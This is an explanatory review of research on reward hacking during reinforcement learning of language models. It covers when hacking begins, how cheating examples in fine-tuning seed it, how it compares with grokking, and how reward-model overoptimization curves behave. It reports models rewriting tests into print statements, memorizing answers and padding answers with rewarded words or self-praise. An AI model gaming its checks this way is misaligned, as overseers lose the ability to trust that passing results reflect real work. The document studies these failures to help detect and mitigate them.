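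### Rollouts and the order of prompts

Deng and colleagues found that hacking began earlier when training used more rollouts per prompt, as expected if larger groups include rare hacks more often. But they measured onset in steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per prompt contains four times as many rollouts as a step with 16. With larger groups, hacking could start at an earlier step but after more total rollouts, so it's unclear whether large groups are riskier for a team with a fixed computing budget.

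Starting with the easiest prompts also made hacking start earlier than many other orders did. This order is common because it gives the model early successes to learn from. The researchers suggest that it brings hacking forward because it leaves the hard prompts for the end, where correct answers are rarer and compete less with hacks. This fits the effect of task difficulty described in the previous section.

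The order of prompts could also delay hacking. The researchers designed orders by hand, used the simulator to pick four promising ones and trained with them. On average, it took 96.6% more steps for half of the rollouts to become hacks than with four standard orders. Before that point, the share of correct answers without hacking was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

The comparison somewhat favors the new orders, since one of the four standard orders put the most hack-prone prompts first, which a careful team would avoid. The new orders give a team more useful training before it has to stop, but they left the loophole open and don't make the final model safe.

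The simulator can also identify individual prompts from which hacking spreads. The highest-ranked one asks for the number of ways to colour a grid, and the model's program stored the answers for three grid sizes and returned 0 for all others. In the runs that rewarded passing the examples, such memorized answers were at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass. They still came to dominate, so monitoring only the most common flaw at the start of training can miss the one that matters later.

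### Why the starting rate can mislead

In SimHack, a policy that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach 50%. This may be because the count includes failed hacks. If a policy often tries to rig the tests but earns no reward for it, training will discourage the attempts.

Wu and Tang observed this in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (April 2026). They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two models with three to four billion parameters, on LeetCode problems and let them rewrite the test function. The models tried this in many rollouts from the first step, but most attempts failed because the models' own wrong solutions couldn't pass the new tests. After about ten steps, the models mostly stopped rewriting tests and tried to solve the problems. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, but now replaced the checks with print statements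 that could never fail. By the end of training, the Phi model hacked on 99.9% of test problems and the Llama model on 78.9%.

The pattern appeared with all five seeds in both models. A team that checked at step 15 or 20 would have seen hacking declining and could easily have taken that as good news.

Wu and Tang think the models returned to hacking because they earned too little reward from solving problems honestly. When they replaced the hard problems with easy ones, the Phi model kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking. The Llama model, which solved fewer problems, still did. They then capped the number of correct rollouts that could count towards each update, at values from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models went back to hacking. The problems and the loophole stayed the same, so this is good evidence that honest reward holds hacking back. It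 doesn't explain how the models found the better trick. Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned what would pass by practising honest solving, but they didn't test this.

The starting rate can also mislead when no attempt can fail. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B to give good chat answers, one that wrote out its reasoning first and one that answered directly. A reward model scored the answers, and they added a bonus of half a standard deviation to any answer containing the word "absolutely".

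| Step | Answers with "absolutely", no reasoning | Answers with "absolutely", with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The reasoning model used the word less often at first but adopted it about 30 steps sooner. The whole difference arose early, since once the word appeared in 15% to 19% of answers, both models needed only another 30 steps to use it almost every time. The experiment doesn't show why reasoning sped up the early phase, and with one set of figures per model, some of the gap could be due to chance.

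### How the exploit relates to the task

Wang and colleagues varied the exploit while keeping the training recipe the same. They trained Qwen3-4B either to follow detailed instructions or to answer health questions, and in each run they added a reward bonus of 0.5 for one planted feature. They tried twelve definitions of onset, and the table gives the most common result.

| Rewarded feature | Onset, instructions | Odds ratio | Onset, health | Odds ratio |
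|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain words or phrases | 116 | 1.09 | 91 | 0.91 |
| Warm closing remarks | never | – | 68 | 1.02 |
| Rigid three-part layout | 301 | 0.86 | never | – |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 0.53 | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio shows whether the feature tended to occur in good answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) during the first 60 steps. A value of 0.53 means the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in the rest. Wang and colleagues argue that a feature found mostly in good answers spreads early because training reinforces it along with them, while one found mostly in bad answers spreads later because the reward for quality initially works against it. They think the feature was too rare in the two runs without hacking for the model to discover it in time.

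The pattern in the table is fairly clear, but it rests on six runs, and both low odds ratios come from self-praise. The researchers' extra runs also contradict it. With a bonus of 0.3, the layout had a higher odds ratio than the favoured phrases in health answers (0.88 against 0.79), so it should have started sooner, but it started at step 316 and the phrases at step 133. The same reversal occurred with a bonus of 1.0.

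How hard the feature is to produce probably matters too. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the other three in 95% to 100%. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed when the layout reached 20% of answers (step 171 versus step 169), but the phrases in health answers reached 20% at step 80 instead of step 139.

By the researchers' definition, the layout's onset came earlier with the larger bonus, at step 262 instead of step 316. This seems to result from the definition itself, which requires a minimum gap between proxy and clean reward. The gap equals the size of the bonus times the share of answers that earn it. For a gap of 0.1, a third of all answers must earn a bonus of 0.3, but only a tenth must earn a bonus of 1.0.

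### What the model learned before reinforcement learning

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested how examples of cheating in earlier training affect later hacking. The model plays a number game in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it returns both. It can therefore solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or make the test accept anything. A rollout counts as a hack if the test passes but the original puzzle is unsolved.

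Eight off-the-shelf models with three to eight billion parameters went through reinforcement learning on this task. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the loophole. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though the loophole was available throughout training.

The researchers then gave the models worked solutions to imitate before reinforcement learning, a common step called *supervised fine-tuning*. The solutions came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated without being told to when it couldn't solve a puzzle. The researchers kept every solution that passed the test, as many teams would, including some that cheated. These made up 1.2% of the 15,599 examples, or fewer than 200.

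After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning. But within a few hundred steps, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hack rates of 80% to 90%, and both exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the process on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero. The few cheating examples therefore seem to have caused the later hacking, although a test just before reinforcement learning would have found almost none.

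The examples also affected how the models hacked. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was given examples of cheating, almost always disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which first learned to hack during reinforcement learning, changed the target.

Llama-3.1-8B's hack rate stayed near zero despite the cheating examples, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To test whether the small models had seen too little cheating, the researchers fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. In all three models, hacking began later with 5% than with the higher shares. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a hack rate of about 80% with each share. The 5% set contained 100 cheating examples, about half as many as the larger set that left the model mostly honest. The share of cheating examples therefore seems to matter more than their number, though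 the larger set also gave the model far more practice at honest solutions.

Other researchers have struggled to get models to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and hints in the problem descriptions that make the exploits possible to find. The group trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations, including several attempts per problem and different mixes of exploits and training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Some of the solutions counted as hacks were honest attempts with bugs that weak tests had missed.

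A follow-up suggests that the Qwen models mainly lacked the tendency to hack, not the ability. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 of 26 kinds of exploit and tested them on the rest. When asked to find hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

In August 2026, EleutherAI got a Qwen model to hack by training Qwen3-8B on about 73,000 documents about reward hacking, then restoring its ordinary chat and coding skills with further training. When asked to hack, the resulting model, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, exploited the tests in 2.1% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for the original Qwen3-8B. Under reinforcement learning, it reached near-total exploitation within tens of steps on problem sets rich in the three kinds of exploit it already tended to use,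 but exploitation didn't rise sharply on sets where these were rare. The extra training had also roughly halved its rate of honest solutions, from 15.3% to 7.9%, which left fewer of them for reinforcement learning to reward instead of hacks.

Other models learned to hack with less help. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found that Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B reliably learned to hack in a varied set of coding environments. They also report that the UK AI Security Institute found consistent hacking in GPT-OSS and Olmo 3, a fully open family of models. The institute chose Olmo 3 partly so that it could train an early version on documents about hacks before reinforcement learning, according to its account, *Some Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*.

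Susceptibility seems to depend on the combination of model, earlier training and loophole, not on model family alone. Qwen3-4B hacked readily in the experiments of Deng and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues, where every prompt offered the same simple exploit. Llama-3.2-3B resisted in one of the Countdown experiments but hacked heavily in Wu and Tang's. A clean result in one environment is therefore weak evidence that a model won't hack in another.

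### From planted loopholes to ordinary training

Researchers planted the loophole in nearly all of these experiments. This helps when comparing recipes, because the exploit and the way of counting it stay the same. If hacking starts much later under one recipe across many seeds, the recipe is very likely the reason. The direction of an effect, such as that of scarce honest reward, could plausibly carry over to ordinary training.

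The published step counts at which hacking starts probably don't carry over to other training runs. Researchers who study hacking need it to happen within their budget, so they choose loopholes and models that make it likely. EleutherAI switched to GPT-OSS because the Qwen models didn't hack. That was sensible for its purpose, but if other groups do the same without publishing the runs where no hacking appeared, the published onsets will be too early on average.

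Ordinary training may also have a loophole in only a few of its many environments, which should delay the spread of exploitation, as results from the model trained on hacking documents suggest. But production runs are far longer, which gives models more chances to find exploits that no researcher planted. The run that Reflection AI described was about five times as large as all 325 SimHack runs together.

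Some of the evidence is closer to ordinary practice. Nobody planted the cheating in o4-mini's solutions, and any team that keeps every solution that passes the tests could pick up similar examples. Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for habits that their normal reward model might have encouraged without any bonus. Training raised the share of answers with self-praise by 22 percentage points in the reasoning model and by 11 in the model without reasoning. The model without reasoning added about seven bullet points per answer, compared with three for the reasoning model, and both models' answers grew by about 170 words. So the model that learned to say "absolutely" sooner did not exploit the reward more on every measure.

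## Whether the change is as abrupt as grokking

In *grokking*, a neural network fits its training examples early but starts to get new examples right only much later. The graph of its accuracy on new examples looks much like the graph of late exploitation, with a long flat stretch and then a steep rise. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives reward hacking as another example of abrupt change. Grokking and late exploitation can be about equally steep, but their causes seem mostly different.

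### The original experiment

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to fill in a table of division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, counting returns to 0 after 96, so 90 + 10 makes 3. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. They trained it on half of the table and tested it on the rest.

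The network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it did no better than chance on the held-out half. It improved very little there until about step 100,000 and came close to a perfect score only near step one million.

The rise looks sudden on the usual graph because the time axis is logarithmic. It took about 900,000 steps, roughly nine times as long as the delay before it.

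The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. In another task, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point less data made the median wait 40% to 50% longer. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes the wait five to eight times as long. With much more data, accuracy on training and held-out examples rose at almost the same time.

### What happens during the wait

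Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 got its answers. It turned each number into an angle on a circle, added the angles using trigonometric identities and read off the result. It did this at five "key frequencies", each of which sets how far around the circle the angle moves when the number goes up by one.

Knowing the method, the researchers could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They removed the key frequencies from the network's output and measured how much worse it did on its training examples:

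- **Up to epoch 1,400**, the network memorized the examples without using the key frequencies. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)
- **From epoch 1,400 to 9,400**, removing the frequencies did more and more harm, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was gradually switching to the general method.
- **From epoch 9,400 to 14,000**, it dropped the memorized answers, and test loss fell suddenly.

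So the network had learned the general method before the jump. But the researchers needed the finished network to know what to look for, and they say they can't predict when a jump will happen.

They attribute the switch to *weight decay*, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The general method needs smaller weights than memorizing does, so weight decay favors it. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or another form of regularization. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) gives a related explanation. Networks with large weights can fit the training data, but test loss is low only when the weights are neither too large nor too small. A network that starts with large weights may take a long time to reach that range.

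Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, since Power and colleagues didn't use it in their million-step run. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, also produced grokking without it, in networks whose weights grew during training. They argue that a network first fits the data using its initial features, which is called lazy training, and only later learns features that suit the task. Multiplying the network's output by a larger constant prolongs lazy training. They could lengthen or remove the delay in generalization by changing this constant.

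The timing of the changes also suggests that shrinking weights are sometimes a result of grokking rather than its cause. In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) trained eight networks on modular multiplication and measured how clearly their internal representations separated the possible answers. On average, this measure crossed its alarm threshold 950 steps before held-out accuracy reached 95%, while the size of the weights crossed its threshold 450 steps after. Other thresholds would give different gaps.

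A model simple enough to solve exactly shows what sets the length of the delay. In Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, each example has one faint feature that always gives the right answer and many random features that carry no information. The random features quickly fit most of the training data by coincidence. The contribution θ of the useful feature then grows approximately as

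dθ/ds = θ(1 − β − θ),

where β depends on weight decay. Time s is in units of 1/(2(1−γ)ε), where ε is the strength of the useful feature and γ is the number of random features per example.

With 400 examples, 360 random features, ε = 0.01 and no weight decay, one unit is 500 time steps. The formula gives a wait of about 3,100 steps for 95% test accuracy if θ starts at 0.01, and about 4,250 if it starts at 0.001. Halving ε doubles the wait. Grokking happens here without weight decay. Adding it makes the wait longer, and too much keeps the network from ever reaching the target.

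### Where late exploitation differs

With β = 0, this is also the equation for constant selection, the simplest growth law for an exploit. In both cases, a small quantity grows at a rate proportional to its size, but for different reasons. In the solvable model, θ is proportional to the product of two weights, and while one is small, training barely changes the other. In reinforcement learning, a rare exploit grows slowly because the policy seldom samples it.

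The shape of the curve is weak evidence about the mechanism. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, which has no internal circuits to form. They also caused it in neural networks by adding irrelevant inputs.

| | Grokking | Late exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| What the model learns first | Memorized training answers | Some skill at the intended task |
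| Data | A fixed set of examples, used many times | New rollouts at every step, often for the same prompts |
| Reward for the later behaviour | Little, since training accuracy is already near 100% | Direct, since a successful exploit earns reward |
| What lengthens the wait | Fewer examples, a fainter useful feature, slower feature learning | A rarer exploit, more reward from honest work |
| What jumps | Held-out accuracy, upwards | Hack rate, upwards, often while gold reward falls |

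The most important difference between grokking and late reward hacking is probably in the data. Kumar and colleagues note that grokking can't happen with unlimited data, because training and test loss then fall together, but late reward hacking doesn't need a fixed set of examples. A growing exploit also appears in the training rollouts, where anyone who knew what to look for could count it, while grokking shows up only on held-out examples.

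Exploits that store the test answers look more like grokking in reverse, since a memorized solution replaces a general one. Networks can do this without any reward. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a theory in which memorizing and generalizing circuits compete under weight decay. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorizing when it trains further on too few examples. In reinforcement learning, the simpler explanation is that stored answers earn at least as much reward as real solutions.

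Feature learning could still play a part in both. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) suggest that the way a grokking network replaces its early features also helps networks adapt when their data change, as in reinforcement learning. Temporarily raising the learning rate relative to the size of the weights helped in both settings. An exploit that required the model to form a new internal feature might be delayed in a similar way. This seems unlikely to explain planted words, which the model can already write.

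In at least some cases, reward hacking rises about as steeply as grokking. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the sudden phase took up the last third of the 14,000 epochs. When Bhaskar and colleagues rewarded the word "absolutely" in a model without reasoning, most of the word's rise came in the last 30 of 100 steps.

### Whether the measure creates the jump

A steady process can look abrupt because of how researchers measure it. In this invented run, the odds of hacking grow by the same factor, about 2.7, every 20 steps:

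| Step | Hack rate | | Log odds | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | | −7 | |
| 20 | 0.2% | | −6 | ██ |
| 40 | 0.7% | | −5 | ████ |
| 60 | 1.8% | | −4 | ██████ |
| 80 | 4.7% | █ | −3 | ████████ |
| 100 | 12% | ██ | −2 | ██████████ |
| 120 | 27% | █████ | −1 | ████████████ |
| 140 | 50% | ██████████ | 0 | ██████████████ |
| 160 | 73% | ███████████████ | +1 | ████████████████ |
| 180 | 88% | ██████████████████ | +2 | ██████████████████ |
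| 200 | 95% | ███████████████████ | +3 | ████████████████████ |

The log odds of hacking rise in a straight line, even around step 100, where the hack rate seems to start rising sharply. If something new had started to drive the hacking at that step, the log odds would bend.

In the reasoning model, the measured log odds of "absolutely" rose by 0.07 per step up to step 40 and by 0.16 per step over the next 30. The growth laws for scaled rewards and plain policy gradient both predict this kind of acceleration. Given that the rise from 15% to 96% took 30 steps, they predict that the rise from 1% to 15% would take 36 and 76 steps respectively. It took 40, so we don't need to assume a separate jump. The model without reasoning fits less well. Its rise from 3% to 19% should have taken 21 to 30 steps but took 70, with no visible change in the first 40, though this could be chance.

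*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes a broader version of this objection. Other researchers had reported abilities that were absent in small language models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. Over 92% of such cases in a large collection of tests used one of two all-or-nothing scores. If an answer counts only when all L of its tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) are right, and each is right with probability p, the score is about p^L, which can rise sharply while p rises smoothly. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many edits would correct an answer, the jump disappeared. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance.

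The same could happen with an exploit that needs ten correct actions in a row. If the success rate of each action rises from 50% to 70%, the hack rate rises from 0.1% to only 2.8%. If the success rate then rises to 90%, the hack rate reaches 35%.

Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes, not checkpoints from one run. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) covers intermediate checkpoints from pretraining. On two sets of exam questions, scores began to improve only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. The turning point remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with smooth measures, such as the probability of the right answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also criticizes the test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify jumps. If four models of increasing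 size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the test wouldn't count this as a jump, despite the obvious leap at the end.

So all-or-nothing scores can explain some jumps but not all of them. Even if the log odds rise smoothly, a team still has to deal with the hack rate, which goes from 12% to 88% in 80 steps in the invented run.

### Jumps between models and jumps during training

The best-known evidence that reward hacking appears suddenly comes from comparing models of different sizes. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, using nine flawed proxy rewards. As they made the networks larger, the true reward fell for five of the proxies. For four of these, it dropped sharply at a certain size. The researchers call this drop a *phase transition*.

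In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. The goal was short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged, slowing the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept highway traffic moving and raised the average speed, but the stopped car never finished its journey.

Each network size was a separate training run. The sharp drop means that networks of slightly different sizes ended up behaving very differently, but either behaviour could have developed gradually during training. Nanda and colleagues cite this work as evidence of abrupt reward hacking, and it supports abruptness across model sizes.

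Chance may also contribute to such jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models on addition with different random seeds and tested them on longer numbers. The results fell into separate clusters, even with a continuous measure of error. A jump from one model size to the next could therefore partly reflect which cluster each run landed in.

Pan and colleagues varied training length only in the Atari game, with a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement. True reward rose with the proxy at first, then fell as training continued. They don't report a sudden drop. When they varied network size in the same game, a similar proxy caused no misalignment, so longer training doesn't always have the same effect as a larger network.

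A model also becomes more capable as it trains, so it could pass a threshold partway through a run. This may have happened when Wu and Tang's models found a way to always pass by rewriting the tests. But results across model sizes can't show how common this is.

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the gap between proxy and true reward as often appearing in a sharp transition, citing a 2018 study of Atari agents trained on a learned reward. Pan and colleagues write that the agents in that study "eventually" reached high predicted scores and low actual ones, which shows that the two rewards diverged but not how quickly.

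### How often the onset is sudden

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, studied agents in Atari games, simulated robots, grid worlds and three environments designed to encourage hacking. They class 67% of hacking cases as gradual over training time, 24% as sudden and 9% as intermittent.

These percentages aren't reliable enough to use. The researchers give 10 to 20 episodes as an example of a sudden onset and more than 200 as an example of a gradual one, but they give no rule for cases in between. They also don't say whether the percentages are of runs, episodes or something else.

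The number of episodes is also a problem. Fifteen environments, five algorithms and ten seeds make 750 runs, so the 15,247 episodes come to about 20 per run, yet the researchers report that hacking began between episodes 200 and 800. They may have analysed only a sample of the episodes, but 20 per run would be too few to tell a sudden onset from a gradual one.

Experts labelled only 2,156 of the episodes. The researchers counted each of the others as hacking if at least three of their six automatic detectors flagged it, a method they acknowledge is circular. The detectors also took 12 episodes on average to detect hacking, about as long as a sudden onset lasts.

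Even accurate percentages would be hard to apply to language models. In a run with 128 rollouts per step, 200 episodes is less than two steps, so an onset that counts as gradual in this study would look instantaneous.

The language-model experiments suggest that abruptness depends on the exploit. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the favoured phrases appeared suddenly, while the rigid layout developed gradually. In Wu and Tang's runs, the hacking declined and then returned, so it would probably count as intermittent. Researchers planted the loopholes in all of these runs, so even counting every run wouldn't show what share of hacking starts suddenly in ordinary training.

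## How true performance rises and then falls against a learned reward model

When a policy trains against a learned reward model, its true performance often rises, levels off and then slowly falls. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022, and later work on overoptimization often builds on their curves. They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters.

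The researchers optimized the policy against the proxies in two ways. The first was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n answers to each prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. This doesn't change the policy's weights. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm than GRPO.

### Two formulas and their peaks

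Let d be the square root of the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the starting one, and let R be the gain in average gold score. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their results well:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its training data, and they differ between the two methods. A larger b makes true performance stop rising sooner.

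R peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is bd.

Take a = 1 and b = 0.4 in the formula for reinforcement learning. The peak is then at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, or about 20 nats of KL divergence, with a gain of 1.79. (The researchers scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1.)

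If optimization stops at a distance d that is x times the distance at the peak, the share of the peak gain achieved is x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning and 1 − (x − 1)² for best-of-n sampling, whatever the values of a and b.

| d relative to the peak | KL divergence in the example | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning | Share of peak gain, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 nats | 85% | 75% |
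| 0.75 | 11 nats | 97% | 94% |
| 1 | 20 nats | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 31 nats | 97% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 45 nats | 89% | 75% |
| 2 | 80 nats | 61% | 0% |

Under reinforcement learning, a policy that goes 25% past the peak distance loses about 3% of its gain in true performance, and one that goes to twice the peak distance loses nearly 40%. The KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the distance d, which is its square root, grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A run that peaks at step 1,000 would therefore lose about 3% of its gain by step 1,250 and nearly 40% by step 2,000.

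The best-of-n formula has passed a stricter test than the reinforcement learning formula. The researchers chose it from results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They chose the reinforcement learning formula by trying several. It can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives either extrapolated worse or needed another constant.

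The best-of-n formula also has theoretical support for small changes to the policy. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) derive a gain of approximately A√KL + B·KL for a policy that gradually shifts probability towards answers with high proxy scores. This is the best-of-n formula with A = a and B = −b. A is √2 times the covariance between proxy score and true quality, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy score. The researchers estimated A and B from human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, then used them to predict gains on other items. Including B made the predictions more accurate. However, they tested only up to 0.1 nats, and a negative B at such small distances shows that gains are slowing but doesn't establish that quality will later fall.

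### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose that an answer's proxy score is its true score plus independent noise, and that the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points above average on the proxy then has an expected true score one point above average. Selecting harder on the proxy therefore keeps raising the expected true score, though only half as fast as the proxy score.

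Gao and colleagues think the fall in true performance comes mostly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where extra length helps.

One of their questions was what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 by proxy score described a tornado and scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had the highest score on both measures, 0.95 and 0.55. So gold scores for a single question can rise and fall irregularly, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

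### Flat tops and sudden drops

If the curve is smooth, a team can evaluate rarely and lose little. If true performance peaks at step 1,000 and the team evaluates every 250 steps, at least one evaluated checkpoint will be within 125 steps of the peak, wherever the evaluations start. That checkpoint keeps at least 99% of the peak gain under the formula for reinforcement learning.

A discrete exploit, such as a rigged test or a rewarded phrase, can spread to most rollouts within tens of steps. In the invented run below, the smooth curve peaks at step 1,000 while an exploit is spreading. The odds that a rollout uses the exploit grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 20 steps, and answers that use it are no better than the starting policy's.

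| Step | Gain without the exploit | Rollouts that use the exploit | Gain with the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| 1,060 | 100% | 12% | 88% |
| 1,100 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,140 | 99% | 88% | 12% |
| 1,250 | 97% | 100% | 0% |

In evaluations at steps 750 and 1,000, the curve would look smooth and near its top, so another 100 steps would seem to matter little. A team that then released the step-1,100 checkpoint would get half the gain it expected. It would do much better to release the last checkpoint it had evaluated.

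True quality can fall both gradually and suddenly in the same run, because a reward can have many weak biases and one strong loophole. Weak biases towards length or bullet points affect many prompts a little, so true quality drifts down. A loophole that works on most prompts can add a sudden drop. Average quality can also fall gradually when an exploit takes over suddenly on each prompt, but at different training steps for different prompts.

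The speed of the decline also varies in practice. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes runs rewarded using written rubrics. On a separate medical benchmark, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In the science runs, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Image generators can follow the same pattern. In *GRPO-Guard* (2025), gold scores fell sharply while proxy scores rose rapidly.

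The smooth curves from Gao and colleagues' 2022 paper may also be a poor guide to stronger models. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

### Better reward models and more data

Larger proxy reward models made the peak higher and moved it further from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy, while b fell smoothly as the proxies grew. The peak depends exponentially on b, so small changes in b have a large effect. In the worked example, cutting b by 10%, from 0.40 to 0.36, moves the peak from 20 to 35 nats and raises the gain from 1.79 to 2.13. The peak is therefore hard to predict for a new reward model, since a 10% error in b would misplace it by a similar amount.

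More training data for the reward model also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even the larger proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further gain required far more data.

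A reward model's overall accuracy may matter less than its accuracy on the best answers, which *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues largely determines the result of training. This makes sense because a policy writes more of these answers as it improves.

A team can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds, each time training a new reward model on comparisons of the latest policy's answers. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million and a gold model with seven billion. In the first round, the gold score collapsed to negative values beyond a divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence if the policy had restarted from its original weights each round. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked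 best.

Gao and colleagues had predicted that such rounds would help. If k rounds cover a total distance d in equal parts, their formula gives an extra gain of b·d·log k, assuming that a and b stay the same and each round continues from the last policy. But in experiments by Wolf and colleagues, continuing from the last policy worked badly because policies that had already overoptimized often failed to recover. A team that repairs its reward model late in a run should therefore probably return to an early checkpoint before resuming training.

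### Direct preference methods

Overoptimization can happen without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A constant β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. They measured how often GPT-4 judged the models' summaries to be better than the human-written ones in the data.

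As the divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With a weak constraint, the models did best after training on only a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the results don't show that the formula's logarithm is right. *RePO* (2025) applies the same formula to a method that never calculates the KL divergence, replacing d with the average margin between preferred and rejected answers.

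The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest overoptimized much less, and hardly at all with IPO. In these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so this may be another case of larger reward models being harder to exploit.

Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs had a clear relationship with the win rate. A team therefore can't use either to choose a checkpoint and has to test the summaries directly.

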